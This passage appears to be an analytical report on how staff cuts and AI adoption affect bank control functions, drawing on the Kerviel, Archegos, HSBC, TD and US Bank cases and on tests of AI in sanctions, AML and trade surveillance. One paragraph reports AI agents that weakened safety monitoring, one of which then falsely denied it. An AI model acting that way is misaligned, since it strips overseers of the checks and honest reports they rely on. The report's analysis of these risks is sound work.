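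More people doing the same work would therefore have closed the same alerts, perhaps faster. PwC described this as a confusion between resolving discrepancies and checking the explanations for them. Staffing may still have contributed, since an overworked clerk has reason to accept the first plausible answer and a junior one may hesitate to question a trader. PwC's comments on workload and seniority suggest this, but they do not show that fully staffed teams would have asked harder questions.

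The case also offers some support for automation. PwC noted that different units each ran part of the controls, which made it difficult for anyone to see all the warning signs together. A system that combined all 74 alerts about one trader might have exposed him months earlier. But it would also have had to check his explanations against other records, because the staff's mistake was to clear discrepancies without doing so.

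Concealment and possible help from inside the bank are rival explanations to thin staffing. The inspectors said that a middle-office assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, but they could not question him because of the criminal investigation, and they left the question of collusion to the courts. If he did collude, the lesson for staffing would change, because the right control post was filled, but by someone working for the trader. Kerviel also began the fraud on a small scale in 2005, under a manager who tolerated some unauthorised trading, so the vacancy cannot explain how it started.

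### How far to trust the investigators

Outside researchers rarely get this kind of access. Paul, Weiss could compare what managers said in 2021 with what they had written in 2020, and it could count departures by rank. It also interviewed former employees, whereas Société Générale's inspectors could not interview Kerviel's former manager, who supervised him until January 2007, because that manager no longer worked for the bank. Such gaps matter for research on staff cuts, since the people who have left may know best what their teams could no longer do.

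Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The inspectors searched for alerts about Kerviel after they knew he was guilty, while the clerks had seen them one at a time, over many months and across several departments. Archegos stood out even at the time, among hundreds of broken limits, because it had exceeded one limit 25 times over, appeared in the short weekly list for senior managers and had its own discussion at the committee's first meeting.

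The investigators also relied on accounts from people who could be blamed for the loss. Credit Suisse took action against 23 employees over Archegos and dismissed nine of them. Employees facing blame had good reason to say the team was overstretched, and senior executives had good reason to say nobody had told them about the problem. The findings about who left, and the emails from the autumn of 2020, are therefore more reliable than later recollections of how busy the team was.

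Whoever pays for an investigation may influence what it examines. Credit Suisse's board commissioned a report that found no evidence that anyone had warned the board about Archegos. That finding is probably right, because the investigators checked it against board papers, which mentioned Archegos only once, on page 47 of an appendix. The investigators also criticised the bank's "injudicious cost-cutting", but they examined the actions of managers below the board in far more detail than who had set the cost targets that thinned out the risk staff.

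Société Générale was in a weaker position because its own employees led the inquiry. They concluded that Kerviel's superiors had not known about his hidden positions. According to the French news site Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors had known of his excesses, which they denied. PwC could not settle the matter because it did not investigate the fraud or formally review the inspectors' work. It did report that the inspection department had identified some of the weak controls before the fraud came to light and that the bank had been slow to fix them. The inspectors were therefore partly examining what had happened to their own earlier warnings. But the bank also listed separate inquiries by criminal investigators and the French securities regulator, so it had a reason not to publish anything they could easily disprove.

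These interests could bias a finding of understaffing in either direction. Such a finding embarrasses the executives who set budgets, but a bank may find it easier to admit than that its managers understood a risk and accepted it for profit. A bank can also say that it has fixed understaffing by hiring people.

Neither investigation could compare the thinned-out team with a similar one that had kept its experienced staff. Archegos offers an unusual chance to do so, because several banks dealt with the same client in the same month. According to public reports cited by Credit Suisse's investigators, Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. If the banks with immaterial losses had also kept more of their senior risk staff, there would be much stronger evidence that the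 cuts at Credit Suisse contributed to its loss. However, different deposit rates and faster selling could also explain the difference in losses, and a law firm working for one bank has no access to the staffing records of the others.

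## How well AI does control and compliance work

AI that reviews customers or transactions can raise a false alarm about an innocent customer or miss a guilty one. Banks notice false alarms quickly because analysts spend much of their day clearing them. A bank learns of a missed case only if someone else finds it, so banks mostly publish figures on false alarms. Missed cases matter more for deciding whether a bank can do without its analysts, and most available figures on them come from tests with invented customers.

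### Where banks use it

*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (European Banking Authority, 2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI of some kind. They use it to check new customers' identities, search for money-laundering patterns and monitor fraud, but also to take minutes, so the 92% gives little idea of how much control work the software does.

In mid-2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest eurozone banks, asked 13 banks about their use of AI. According to its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those that used AI against fraud reported fewer false alarms and lower fraud losses. They used older machine-learning methods that learn from past cases, not generative AI, and all of them kept people involved, either to decide cases or to look into complaints afterwards. The ECB published these answers without assessing them. It also noted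 that few of the banks had an explicit procedure for when the AI fails. The obvious fallback is for staff to take the work back, which is harder after job cuts.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have since been applied to control work. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* reported that both banks were turning to AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for damaging news about a customer and calculates a risk score. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents agents that draft suspicious activity reports. Its developers say the agents do this faster and more accurately than traditional methods.

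Compliance software already has a poor record in some firms. In July 2025 the EBA said that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of such tools, not all of which use AI. It blamed a lack of in-house expertise, poor governance and insufficient oversight (EBA, 2025). A bank that dismisses experienced compliance staff while installing new software risks making all three problems worse.

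### One system from data to decision

The Singapore bank OCBC uses AI to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on the proceeds of fraud. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at the bank, explain the system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. It works in five steps:

1. Software collects payment, account-opening, device and watchlist records and turns them into 280 measures for each customer, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out.
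2. A statistical model that has learnt from past cases scores each customer from 0 to 1. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week.
3. A score of 0.8 or more produces an alert. The system picks the ten measures that most affected the score, and a language model turns them into a written explanation.
4. One of three full-time analysts reads the explanation, investigates and decides whether the customer is a mule.
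5. The explanation lists each warning sign with the measures behind it, and the analyst's verdict goes back into the data that the bank uses to retrain the model.

In the first month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, up from 61% under the bank's old rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 130 to about 270. These are the bank's own figures, but they come from real customers and are good evidence for the system.

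The bank also reported that in a test on four weeks of December 2025, about one mule in five scored below 0.8 and produced no alert. The true share of missed mules is probably higher, because the test covered only reviewed cases and so left out any mule that neither the police nor an analyst had noticed.

The number of analysts also limits how low the cut-off can go. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 because it gave the best balance between missed mules and false alarms, but they add that a lower cut-off would find more mules and produce more alerts than the team could handle. The analysts can investigate about 100 cases a week. If OCBC dismissed an analyst, it would have to raise the cut-off or let a backlog grow. The FFIEC's manual warns against raising a cut-off to suit staff numbers. With a higher cut-off, the bank would miss more mules, but its headline figure, the share of alerts that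 analysts confirm, would probably improve.

### Clearing sanctions alerts

Banks must also check that their customers are not on sanctions lists. Software compares customers' names with the lists and raises an alert for each possible match, and a junior analyst clears the alerts where the customer is not the one listed. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) gave this work to three language models that a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut works for a Turkish bank but used no bank data.

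The test had 12,200 invented customers, including 1,200 based on people on the British and EU lists, many with small changes to their names or birth dates. The models could clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, and the written policy required them to ignore minor differences in dates and spelling. Huyut compared the models with a fixed rule that cleared an alert only if the birth dates conflicted.

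| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | None | 24.4 | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 | Treated a minor date difference as a conflict |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 | Cleared alerts against its own analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 0.6 | Treated a variant of a name as a different name |

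Gemma removed 98% of the false alarms that the rule sent to investigators, so it would look best by the measure banks usually publish. But it also cleared 17 of the 1,097 listed people in the comparison, while the rule cleared none. Huyut at first found the models about as safe as the rule, then discovered that 21 listed people had birth dates that really did conflict with the list. The table excludes them.

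The name-matching software, which runs before the AI reviews any alerts, caused the largest losses of true matches. It found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, and neither a human nor an AI analyst can review an alert that was never raised. Huyut suggests that a rule should compare the dates and a language model should judge only the names, with people checking a sample of the alerts the model clears, but did not test this combination.

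### Finding laundering in transaction records

Language models did much worse when they had to pick out laundering from the transactions themselves. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a computer-generated set of bank transfers. Without worked examples, six of the seven flagged 98% to 100% of the illicit transfers, but only because they flagged almost everything. In the full data, about one transfer in 800 was illicit, and about the same share of the models' flags were correct.

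The test was partly unfair because the prompts did not identify which transfer the model had to judge, and about 9% of the cases in the main set left the transfer out entirely. The researchers have corrected the prompts but have not rerun the models. They also checked 1,000 answers for the wording of a well-reasoned verdict, and 56% of the wrong verdicts passed. This result is more worrying because auditors often rely on written reasons.

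Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tried to make the reasons AI gives for its decisions more reliable. Their system must cite a numbered piece of evidence for each important claim before it dismisses, monitors or escalates an alert. On synthetic data, 98% of its citations were valid, but its score for escalation, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.62 out of 1. A system that missed 38% of the alerts it should escalate, and was wrong about 38% of those it did escalate, would get the same score. An auditor who judged the system by its citations would therefore overrate its decisions.

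### Trade and message surveillance

Deutsche Bank's surveillance tool, dbSherpa, reviews trades that other software has flagged as possible market abuse. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), who run Evident, a firm that tracks banks' use of AI, describe how it works. AI agents, mostly using Google's Gemini model, gather the trading records, market data and messages and write a commentary. A "critic" agent questions the draft several times before an analyst sees it. The analyst decides whether to close or escalate the alert.

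The bank says the tool has cut false positives by 25%. It gave Evident no figure for missed cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool also makes analysts more likely to close alerts about real abuse. Even if it does not, analysts must still review the remaining three quarters of false positives, so the reduction would justify a smaller team at most. The bank plans to hand more surveillance tasks to agents over time. According to PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading*, it also wants them to monitor traders' and salespeople's communications for problems such as confidential information sent to a personal email address.

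In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often four language models missed market manipulation and how often they raised false alarms. They created 900 fictional trading records, half of them part of a manipulation, and asked the models to judge each record from the trades around it.

| Method | Manipulative records caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 63% |
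| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 60% |
| Fixed rules | 72% | 80% |
| Simple statistical classifier | 90% | 90% |

The classifier had an advantage over the language models because it had learnt from 900 labelled examples and they had none, but a bank with its own past cases could train one too. Flagging every record would have made half the flags right, so Kimi's 60% is poor. Manipulation is rare in real trading, so a much smaller share of flags would be right there.

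Luo and colleagues also tested whether a trader's explanation could sway the models, using 128 orders that broke trading rules or account limits. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 6% of them when it saw only the order and the rules, and 15% when it also read the trader's reasoning. An explicit instruction to check cut this to under 2%. The trader's reasoning had no clear effect on the other three models. Control staff at Société Générale were swayed in the same way when they closed alerts on Jérôme Kerviel's word.

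### Reconciliation and audit

Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, gave six language models the invoices, bank statements and contracts of invented businesses and asked for accounting entries and a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. The six included GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, so the scores are probably out of date.

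The way the models failed may last longer. In one part of the test, software told a model when its balance sheet did not match its own entries and let it try again. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at noticing contradictions between the source documents. Banks reconcile their accounts largely to find such contradictions, and a bank that judged its AI by how often the totals agreed would miss this decline.

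There is less evidence on control testing. In 2025, ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, tested chatbots on audit planning and found that they gave different answers about the same company. One judged the risk to be low and missed that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might point to weak controls. An auditor who relied on that answer could overlook the effects of a staff cut.

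### How the staff compare

None of these tests had bank analysts review the same cases as the AI, so they don't show whether a 2% miss rate on sanctions alerts is worse than an analyst's or much better. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that an earlier AML study also lacked this comparison.

People miss a lot, as HSBC's overdue reports showed. HSBC's analysts had about three minutes for each alert, while the models in Huyut's test typically took 1.4 to 9.4 seconds.

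AI also makes it practical to check everything. If a team catches every suspicious case it reads but has time to read only a tenth of them, it finds 10%. An AI system that reads them all but misses one in five finds 80%. The gain is largest where nobody was checking before, as with the 92% of transactions that TD Bank did not monitor. Where analysts already read every alert properly, replacing them with AI saves money but finds more crime only if the AI is better at the work. Better monitoring also creates more work for investigators, as TD's test of its new system suggested, so the strongest argument for using AI, that it can check everything, does not support cutting staff.

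### Average and consistent performance

An average score can hide mistakes that a model makes every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, used 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer four versions of the same question correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16. Those five models averaged 86%.

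If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The higher figure of 86% means that the models answer most questions correctly every time and fail repeatedly on a few.

A 3% error rate could mean that a bank misses a random 3% of suspicious customers, or that it misses every customer of a certain kind. Criminals can exploit a consistent error, because a method that worked once will probably work again. Running the same model twice on each case will not fix it. Images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which is more of a concern for identity checks that use photographed passports than for work on transaction data.

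Human testers working with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether a person would repeat the same mistake.

AI performance on compliance tasks is similarly unstable. In the trading test, Luo and colleagues found that changing the wording and order of the instructions while keeping the evidence the same lowered Claude Fable's combined score by 8 points. Replacing account names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones lowered the four models' scores by 8 to 18 points. A bank that edits a model's instructions after testing it has to test the model again.

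AI agents can also interfere with the controls around them. In October 2026 ABC News reported two cases at the AI company OpenAI in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Neither case involved a bank, but a compliance agent told to clear a queue and able to change monitoring cut-offs could do what TD's managers did when they switched rules off. Banks can prevent this by not letting the agent change the cut-offs.

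### The same blind spot in every check

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two independent checks each miss 5% of bad payments, about one bad payment in 400 gets past both. If one AI model does both checks and misses the same payments each time, one in 20 gets through, the same as with a single check.

Such a blind spot can be specific. In Huyut's results, DeepSeek made 20 of its 21 mistakes on customers whose birth date differed slightly from the list, for example with the day and month swapped. A bank that used it to open accounts, clear sanctions alerts and review old files could wrongly approve the same person all three times. The critic in dbSherpa may share the blind spots of the agents it questions if it runs on the same Gemini model, though it can still catch their one-off mistakes.

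Using different models helps. The three in Huyut's test usually failed for different reasons. In the trading test, Kimi was much better than Claude Fable at spotting pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders push up a price and then sell, but worse at spotting excessive trading. Different models are still not fully independent, since all four in the trading test relied on the suggestive account names. People share blind spots too, as the departments that closed the Kerviel alerts did.

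The problem can also spread between banks. PYMNTS reported that the Japanese bank Nomura and another global bank were considering training surveillance models together. A model trained on both banks' past cases would probably learn more than one trained on a single bank's. But a trader who found a way past it at one bank could then use the same method at the other.

### People who check the AI

Most banks say a person will catch the AI's mistakes. The ECB found that banks interpret this differently, and that for some loan decisions the person's only role was to explain the result to customers who asked.

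Experts often defer to AI when it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 breast scans, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were not a dependable safeguard against AI errors.

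Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. They also corrected 29 of their own mistakes with its help. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Over-reliance was weak or absent when experts worked in their own field, which is a fair reason to expect compliance analysts to do better than the average volunteer.

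There is less evidence from finance, and it concerns trust more than mistakes. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers had to agree on a patent's value with an auditor. Managers at companies that used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. The experiment did not test whether they would accept a wrong figure. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey in which 26% of executives said that AI errors had reached their board or outside audiences, so some mistakes are getting past reviewers.

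#### Does volume make it worse?

Staff cuts usually leave each reviewer with more AI decisions to check. In the tissue-sample experiment, experts under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors when they followed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In compliance work, agreeing that an alert is harmless may take one click, while disagreeing means opening an investigation and writing it up, so a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to agree.

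Rare mistakes are also hard to find by sampling. In Huyut's test, about one in 100 customers whom Gemma cleared was on a sanctions list, because the test included many listed people, while real banks have very few. If one clearance in 10,000 were wrong, a reviewer who checked 500 at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing a mistake. After months of finding none, even a careful reviewer may start to skim.

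Reviewers can also miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of research on over-reliance, adds that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, unless checking the answer is much easier than doing the task. This is a risk for systems like OCBC's, whose analysts find the written explanations helpful. There is better evidence for making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. But deciding a case without the AI takes about as long as it did before the bank adopted AI, so a bank that has cut most of its analysts can do this for only a small share of cases.

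## Which control functions weaken first

Suppose a bank's monitoring software produces 10,000 alerts a month, and 100 analysts can each close 110. The team can handle 11,000 alerts, so it has a little slack. The bank buys an AI system that it expects to close half the alerts, and cuts the team to 60. If the AI works as expected, 5,000 alerts remain for a team that can close 6,600.

Now suppose the AI closes only 30%. This is plausible, since Deutsche Bank says its AI tool for trading alerts cut false positives by 25%. The remaining alerts are probably harder, so suppose each takes a quarter longer and an analyst closes 88 a month.

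| What happens | Alerts left for staff each month | Alerts 60 analysts can close | Unread after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI closes half, the rest take as long as before | 5,000 | 6,600 | None |
| AI closes half, the rest take a quarter longer | 5,000 | 5,280 | None |
| AI closes 30%, the rest take as long as before | 7,000 | 6,600 | 4,800 |
| AI closes 30%, the rest take a quarter longer | 7,000 | 5,280 | 20,640 |

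If cases get harder and the AI also performs worse than expected, the bank ends up with more than 20,000 unread alerts, though it could handle the first problem alone and nearly handle the second. With that backlog, a new alert would wait about four months for review. Rehiring 20 analysts would only just stop the backlog from growing, and rehired analysts would need almost another year to clear it even if all 40 came back.

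The managers would know about this problem because the queue would grow by 1,720 alerts a month from the start. They might never learn that the AI was closing alerts wrongly. Suppose it closes half the alerts, as planned, but 2% of those 5,000 closures are wrong (an illustrative rate, as banks rarely publish the real one). The bank would then miss 100 cases a month, or 1,200 a year, and have no backlog. The remaining analysts would have time to spare, and on workload alone the bank would seem to need only 46 of them.

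A random check of 250 AI-closed alerts a month would find about five of these mistakes. The check would take two or three analysts, and cutting their jobs would look like an easy way to save money.

A bank can also eliminate the backlog by raising the cut-offs in its monitoring rules. If the software produced about 7,500 alerts a month instead of 10,000, the bank's 60 analysts could keep up even in the worst case in the table, but customers just below the new cut-offs would go unreviewed.

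### Work that queues and work that can wait

When a bank has too few people to handle work that arrives from outside, the work piles up. Alerts go unread, unmatched entries accumulate in the reconciliations, and sales staff complain that new customers are waiting for their accounts.

Other control work happens only if someone schedules it. No customer is waiting for a threshold test, a new monitoring rule, a training course or a second review of closed cases. No backlog forms, either, when a risk manager stops challenging traders, auditors draw a smaller sample, or one employee starts both entering and approving payments.

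Managers do not always act on a queue they can see. HSBC admitted to the Department of Justice that in December 2008 its Mexican bank had about 675 accounts awaiting closure on suspicion of money laundering. The bank had approved 16 of those closures in 2005, but all the accounts were still open in 2009.

Staff can also keep a queue short by doing the work badly. The OCC (2012) found both a backlog and poorly reviewed closures at HSBC Bank USA, where an analyst had about three minutes per alert.

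TD Bank's routine customer checks failed without causing delays that a manager would have noticed. The Justice Department (2024) describes branches that accepted photocopies or screenshots of Venezuelan passports from a laundering network. The network obtained up to 46 cash cards on one account, although the bank's limit was 15. TD also filed 564 reports of large cash transactions that left out Da Ying Sze, the launderer who had brought in the money. The bank's system filled in the account holder's details in advance, and branch employees regularly failed to add the person making the deposit. Bribery and a wish not to inconvenience customers explain some of this better than thin staffing does. But a bank that measured its customer checks by speed, or its cash reports by number, would not have detected these failures.

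### How US Bank hid a shortage of staff

US Bank is the most fully documented case of a queue of alerts becoming a hidden gap in controls. The bank capped its alerts, and its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, admitted the facts to the Justice Department.

In 2004 the bank began using software that scored how unusual each transaction was. On the vendor's recommendation, it set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of one for every transaction above a certain level of risk. It lowered that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. Managers usually justified the reductions by saying that investigators should concentrate on a newer set of 22 rules, which found more suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the alerts from the six busiest rules.

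For much of this time the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32. As early as 2005, staff wrote that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". In December 2009 the officer in charge of AML told his superior that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports that year than in 2007, with 15.6% more staff, and that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". He asked for a meeting about hiring and got no answer. He asked again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

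The staff knew roughly what the limits missed because they investigated samples of alerts just below the cut-offs. They often found that more than a quarter deserved a report. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests put that share at 30% to 80% for four of the rules. Members of the committee that set the cut-offs wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough people to review the extra alerts.

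In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the affected customers would eventually cross the cut-offs anyway. That claim was based on an analysis of a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason partly because the OCC might ask to read them.

A new AML officer later ordered an end to the monthly limit. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a fixed score that staff chose because it would produce about 500 alerts. That June, a report on wire transfers listed more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

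The tests worked, and the bank dropped them because it could not act on the results. Better testing tools would not have solved that problem, but an AI system that could reliably review the extra alerts might have, if the bank had used it to lower the cut-offs rather than to spend less on investigators.

### What went first in the known cases

The table gives the earliest dated sign of trouble at each of the six firms whose control failures are best documented.

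| Firm | Earliest dated symptom | Function | When outsiders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank | 2005: staff write that alert limits depend on staffing | Setting alert cut-offs | April 2014, when the OCC asked how the bank chose which wire alerts to review |
| HSBC Bank USA | July 2006: regular monthly checks on cash from sister banks stop | Transaction monitoring | By October 2010, when regulators issued public orders |
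| Société Générale | January 2007: Jérôme Kerviel's desk loses its day-to-day supervisor | Challenge to the business | January 2008, when his hidden bets came to light |
| TD Bank | 2008: the bank begins to limit the types of transaction its software checks | Transaction monitoring | 2013, when the OCC criticised how the bank developed its rules |
| Block | 2018: about 18,000 alerts are waiting for review | Alert review | By 2025, when New York issued its order |
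| Credit Suisse | Spring 2020: Archegos begins to exceed a risk limit regularly | Challenge to the business | March 2021, when Archegos defaulted |

Hidden work seems to weaken first, since only Block's trouble started with a queue, but several of these dates are weak evidence about staffing. HSBC stopped its monthly checks before the 2007 hiring freeze, though only one or two people were doing them. TD's admitted facts give no reason for the limits the bank began to set in 2008, so a lack of staff may not have caused them. Investigators can also date a decision to stop a check more easily than the day a queue became unmanageable.

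The dates in the last column are rough too. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned US Bank officials against fitting monitoring to staff size, so the OCC may have suspected something well before 2014. But the bank did not disclose its limits, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts.

#### TD repaired the queue first

The sequence of events at TD is better evidence because staff recorded their reasons at the time. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. In October 2016 executives suspended the project to write the new rules, citing a lack of resources. They revived it briefly in early 2017, then suspended it again, partly because of the cost. TD told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the rules were in development, but never introduced them. By the start of 2018 it had also effectively stopped threshold testing.

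TD's investigators were already short of people in 2016, so the records do not show whether the upkeep of the rules or the review of alerts suffered first. Alert review recovered first. TD spent money on the alert backlog, which managers could count, and extra staff and contractors cleared it in 2020. But TD neglected the upkeep of the rules, and threshold testing stayed almost at a standstill through 2022. In 2020 TD's internal auditors found that many reviews of the rules had been outstanding since 2017, and the findings were still unresolved a year later.

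Internal audit held up better at TD than the functions it examined. In 2018 the auditors also found that the monitoring rules relied on an outdated list of high-risk countries. The boards heard about the auditors' findings and the plans to fix them. Credit Suisse's auditors reported the bank's broken risk limits months before Archegos defaulted. The main failure at both banks was that managers did not act on the findings in time. Neither case shows how well internal audit would work after deep cuts to its own staff.

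#### Challenge can go before anything else looks wrong

By 2020 the risk team that dealt with Archegos at Credit Suisse had lost much of its experience. Investigators found other signs of weakness that would not have shown up as a backlog (Credit Suisse, 2021). The business's own risk committee had stopped meeting, and the bank's risk committees worked from data four to six weeks old. The analyst responsible for Archegos had about 100 clients by then, compared with 15 to 20 in his previous job at the bank.

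The effects became visible later, when clients broke their limits and nobody corrected the breaches. The auditors counted 1,004 breaches. Of these, 180 came from new trades or changes in collateral, which staff can control more directly than market movements, and even those had been open for 47 days on average. On 12 March 2021, two weeks before the default, the bank renewed $13 billion of Archegos's bets for two years, apparently by mistake. The investigators did not think the renewal changed the outcome.

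Société Générale also fits this pattern of experienced people leaving before limits slip. One manager's departure there was enough for Kerviel to sign off the earnings on his own main account two months later.

### The reasons companies give for weak controls

Six firms with spectacular failures are a poor sample, so it helps to look at less dramatic cases. US-listed companies must disclose a "material weakness" when there is more than a remote chance that their controls would let a significant accounting error through. In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Ge and McVay (2005) collected 493 such weaknesses that 261 companies disclosed between August 2002 and November 2004.

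Problems in particular accounts, such as inventory, were the largest category, with 119. Training was second, with 82, and companies often described this as a lack of qualified staff and resources. Failures to separate duties and failures to reconcile accounts each accounted for 45, and technology for only 14. So managers across all industries blamed people far more often than systems.

Banks and insurers reported about 36 of the 472 weaknesses for which the industry was known, including about six on separation of duties, six on reconciliation and only two on training. Separation of duties and reconciliation could plausibly weaken after a staff cut, because both need enough people to keep tasks apart. But a dozen disclosures are too few to show which functions weaken first. Ge and McVay also note that inadequate separation does not always come from having too few accounting staff.

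The data have other limits. Managers wrote the descriptions themselves, and the disclosures cover financial reporting, not money laundering or trading risk. The data also predate almost everything banks now call AI.

Ge and McVay suggested that struggling companies might be downsizing in ways that left gaps in their controls. Companies with control weaknesses had a median return on assets of -3%, against 1% for other companies. However, they did not measure layoffs, and auditors may simply look harder at a company in trouble.

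Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, found that company-wide control weaknesses, such as poor internal audit or a lack of accounting expertise, predicted accounting fraud by top managers, but weaknesses in a single account or process did not. Of the companies whose auditors reported a material weakness of either kind between 2004 and 2007, 2.49% later turned out to have such a fraud, compared with 0.92% of similar companies without a reported weakness.

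Disclosing a weakness might help investigators find a fraud that would otherwise have stayed secret. To allow for this, Donelson and colleagues left out cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the disclosure, and the link remained. Their result covers only a narrow kind of failure, executives falsifying accounts, but it suggests that a bank should worry more about losing expertise and audit than about a slow reconciliation. A bank can also lose expertise and audit without a backlog of work building up.

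Companies also often disclose weaknesses late. Donelson and colleagues cite Rice and Weber, who found that most companies that had to correct their accounts did not report their existing weaknesses until after they announced the correction. These records therefore mostly contain weaknesses that somebody had already found.

#### Supervisors' warnings

Supervisors' private warnings to banks would give a fuller picture, because they come before any fine and go to many banks that supervisors never penalise. In February 2026 Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, which calls these warnings "matters requiring attention", told bank chief executives that the agency was reviewing all outstanding ones that had not yet led to enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). The review focuses on material harm and on risks to a bank's financial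 condition.

A lapsed threshold test does not harm a bank's finances until the authorities fine the bank, so warnings about such lapses may be among those the OCC drops. If so, a fall in the number of warnings after 2026 would be weak evidence that controls had improved. At the same time, the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) supports AI as a way for banks to automate core operations.

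### How firm the order is

The best-supported conclusion is that banks short of control staff put off the upkeep of their monitoring systems. Employees at TD and US Bank recorded at the time that a lack of resources was the reason, so this conclusion does not depend on what investigators later inferred. It is less certain that upkeep weakens before alert review, because both can decline in the same months, but upkeep probably stays weak for longer. The evidence on challenge to the business comes from two trading disasters with many other causes, and there is almost no evidence on internal audit.

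The records have two opposite biases. Backlogs produce weekly figures and worried emails that investigators can find years later, but skipped tests leave little evidence, so the records omit banks that neglected their testing but had no scandal. The cases therefore probably overstate how often understaffing shows up as a backlog. On the other hand, investigators who already know about a laundering network will search for every rule that should have caught it, and they will find old lapses that had little to do with staffing.

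None of the six firms had replaced its analysts with AI, and doing so could change the order in which control functions weaken. At TD and Block, a growing queue eventually forced the firm to bring in more people. If AI keeps the queue short, managers won't face that pressure, even though there will be more upkeep to do. Someone has to check what the AI closes and retest it whenever the bank changes the AI's instructions or the vendor changes the model. A bank that has cut staff because the queue is under control may have nobody to do this.

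AI could instead strengthen control functions. A consultant found in 2018 that TD's threshold testing took twice as long as the industry average, and AI might make such work much faster. It could review thousands of cases below the cut-offs, where US Bank's investigators managed a few dozen. A bank that spent part of its savings on this work might maintain its controls better than before. But banks under pressure have postponed such work, and AI gives executives no new reason to prioritize it.

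### Early warning signs

Some signs of hidden weakening appeared years before the fines and losses, and a bank could count most of them.

| Function | Sign to look for | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Alert review | Analysts close alerts faster, with no better tools or easier cases | HSBC, 2008 |
| Threshold testing | Many cases just below the cut-offs turn out to deserve a report | US Bank, by 2009 |
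| Monitoring rules | Nearly every change reduces the number of alerts | TD, 2014 to 2022 |
| Referrals by employees | Compliance staff ask branches to send fewer | TD, August 2020 |
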